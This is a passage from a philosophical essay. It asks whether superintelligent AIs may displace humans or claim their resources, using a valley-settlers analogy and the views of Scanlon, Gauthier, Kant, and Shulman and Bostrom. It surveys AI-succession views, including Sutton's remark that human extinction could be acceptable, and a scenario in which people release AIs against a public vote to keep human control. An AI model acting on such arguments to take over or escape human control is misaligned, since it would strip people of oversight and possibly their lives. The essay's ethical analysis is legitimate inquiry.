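Under Scanlon's test, an AI with vast resources has weaker grounds for rejecting sharing. A human newcomer shut out of the valley could complain of having to live on 80 measures, but an AI that can use the rest of the solar system has no comparable complaint about leaving humans the Earth. On the logarithmic scale, the AI loses only 0.0001 by giving up 0.01 percent of its resources, while a human who loses everything dies. If the AI would have used those resources to make copies of itself, the copies it doesn't make never exist and so cannot object. The humans' objection to losing the Earth is therefore much stronger than the AI's objection to leaving it to them, even if there are a billion AIs for every human.

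The same reasoning may entitle humans to more than Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 percent. Their compromise suits a total utilitarian and people who don't want much more than they have. A contractualist will ask why the newcomers should get 99.99 percent of resources that nobody has yet claimed, when some humans may also want to settle space. But humans would have a weak objection to AIs using galaxies that no human will ever reach. If both can have as much as they could reasonably want, neither could easily justify excluding the other.

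Theories of mutual advantage such as Gauthier's give humans the least protection, because those who contribute little and cannot resist have little to bargain with. When the two peoples bargained from what they could get by force, and each newcomer would lose 30 measures by expelling the occupants, the occupants could get 80 each for leaving peacefully. If a stronger newcomer would lose 3 measures by expelling them, the occupants would get only 26 each.

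Shulman and Bostrom say that this kind of theory comes "perilously close" to holding that might makes right. They note that it would justify a large share for humans as long as humans were more powerful. This gives humans a reason to make an agreement with AIs early, but only if the AIs will keep it later, when they could get better terms by breaking it. To keep it then, an AI would need motives other than its own advantage. Gauthier's proviso would not help much either, since it lets the AI take whatever it could have had if humans had been absent.

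A fair AI would not use its power in this way, but if it is impartial in the total utilitarian sense, the human occupants would be no better off. They would be safest with an AI that is impartial in Scanlon's sense or that treats their rights as side constraints.

### Newcomers whom the occupants make

Humans are designing AIs, whereas no colonized people designed its colonizers. Most obviously, this means humans can decline to create the newcomers at all. The occupants of the valley could refuse the newcomers but not stop them from existing. Agar thought we should decline to create such beings if they would rank above us. Some people in the industry say that stopping is impossible because somebody else would go ahead, but the researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that this is a mistake, because nobody can continue at the current pace without huge numbers of chips and the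 energy to run them (testimony on openparliament.ca).

Declining to create AIs would wrong none of them, since none would exist to be wronged. Once AIs exist, though, their makers may owe them more than the occupants owed the human newcomers. The colonizers Kant condemned could have stayed at home, but AIs have nowhere else to go, and humans made them neighbours. Kant held that a people may turn a stranger away only if he would survive it, and an AI that can run only on human computers might not survive being turned away. Even so, a right to refuge would not entitle the AI to the valley.

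Humans can also choose the newcomers' values. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we may engineer digital minds to support human privileges. Many people would object to a parent who engineered a child's genes in a similar way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have no natural default to leave alone, since they must give an AI some values, and that a well-designed AI might have no suppressed desires that conflict with those values. These seem good reasons to think the practice need not be cruel. But an agreement is usually evidence that its terms suit both parties, and the AI's agreement would be weak evidence if its makers had chosen what it would agree to.

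The phrase "humans make the newcomers" is also too broad, because a few companies build the AIs and most of the people whose work and land might be at stake have no say. In the valley, this would be like one family building the newcomers and inviting them in. The other occupants could fairly complain about that family, much as people whose lands a chartered company seized could complain about its shareholders. If an AI company said that humanity had chosen to create AI, most people could reply that they had not made that choice.

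Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue in the universe after we die. If AIs are more like children than invaders, leaving the world to them resembles a bequest. But children usually wait for their parents to die before they inherit, and few people think a son may evict his father from the farm because he would be more productive. Seeing AIs as our children therefore doesn't strengthen the better-use argument.

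The comparison with colonization can also be reversed, since humans may be the ones who take AIs' labour. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether privileging humans over digital minds with the same moral status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Humans would still be the existing landholders, but they might be treating AIs somewhat as colonizers treated the people they enslaved.

### Welcoming or refusing a successor

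Some people hope that AIs will succeed humans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that this idea has gained momentum in recent years and that some of its supporters explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is among the idea's most prominent supporters. In remarks quoted by AI Frontiers, he called succession to AI inevitable and said that human extinction would be OK if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Guillaume Verdon, who wants to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe, thinks staying attached to the human form is counterproductive.

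Sutton's remark is a conditional better-use argument on the largest possible scale, and a total utilitarian could accept it if successors had better lives. People who welcome succession because the more intelligent or fitter kind will win anyway are making a different argument, which doesn't require the successor to be fair or even to feel anything. Conquerors could always say that they had won. Inevitability doesn't justify succession either, since the occupants of the valley might be sure to lose a war against the newcomers and still have every right to the valley.

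Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of succession in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. They care about minds of all sorts and think humanity should build superintelligence someday. But they expect that an AI built in the present rush would probably kill everyone and would be unlikely to fill the universe with flourishing minds. It might not be conscious itself. They also argue that people who value a variety of civilizations cannot safely hand power to a mind that does not, because it would leave no room for other civilizations.

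Most of these objections concern the AIs that companies are likely to build, so they would not apply to an AI known to be fair and to have a rich inner life. However, Yudkowsky and Soares also say that killing everyone who gets in the way of one's vision of the future is what supervillains do. That objection would apply to any AI, however good its vision.

Others would give AIs authority but not ownership of the world. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog 2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values as a result, once people have aligned and tested them well. If people agreed to this, the AI would be the impartial judge with authority that Locke thought the state of nature lacked. *Suicidal Compassion* describes a case in which the public instead votes to keep humans in control, and utilitarians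 who think too much good would be lost this way release the AIs anyway. A consequentialist might excuse them if the AIs really did govern much better. For Kant, the AIs would still have no more authority than the newcomers had over the valley.
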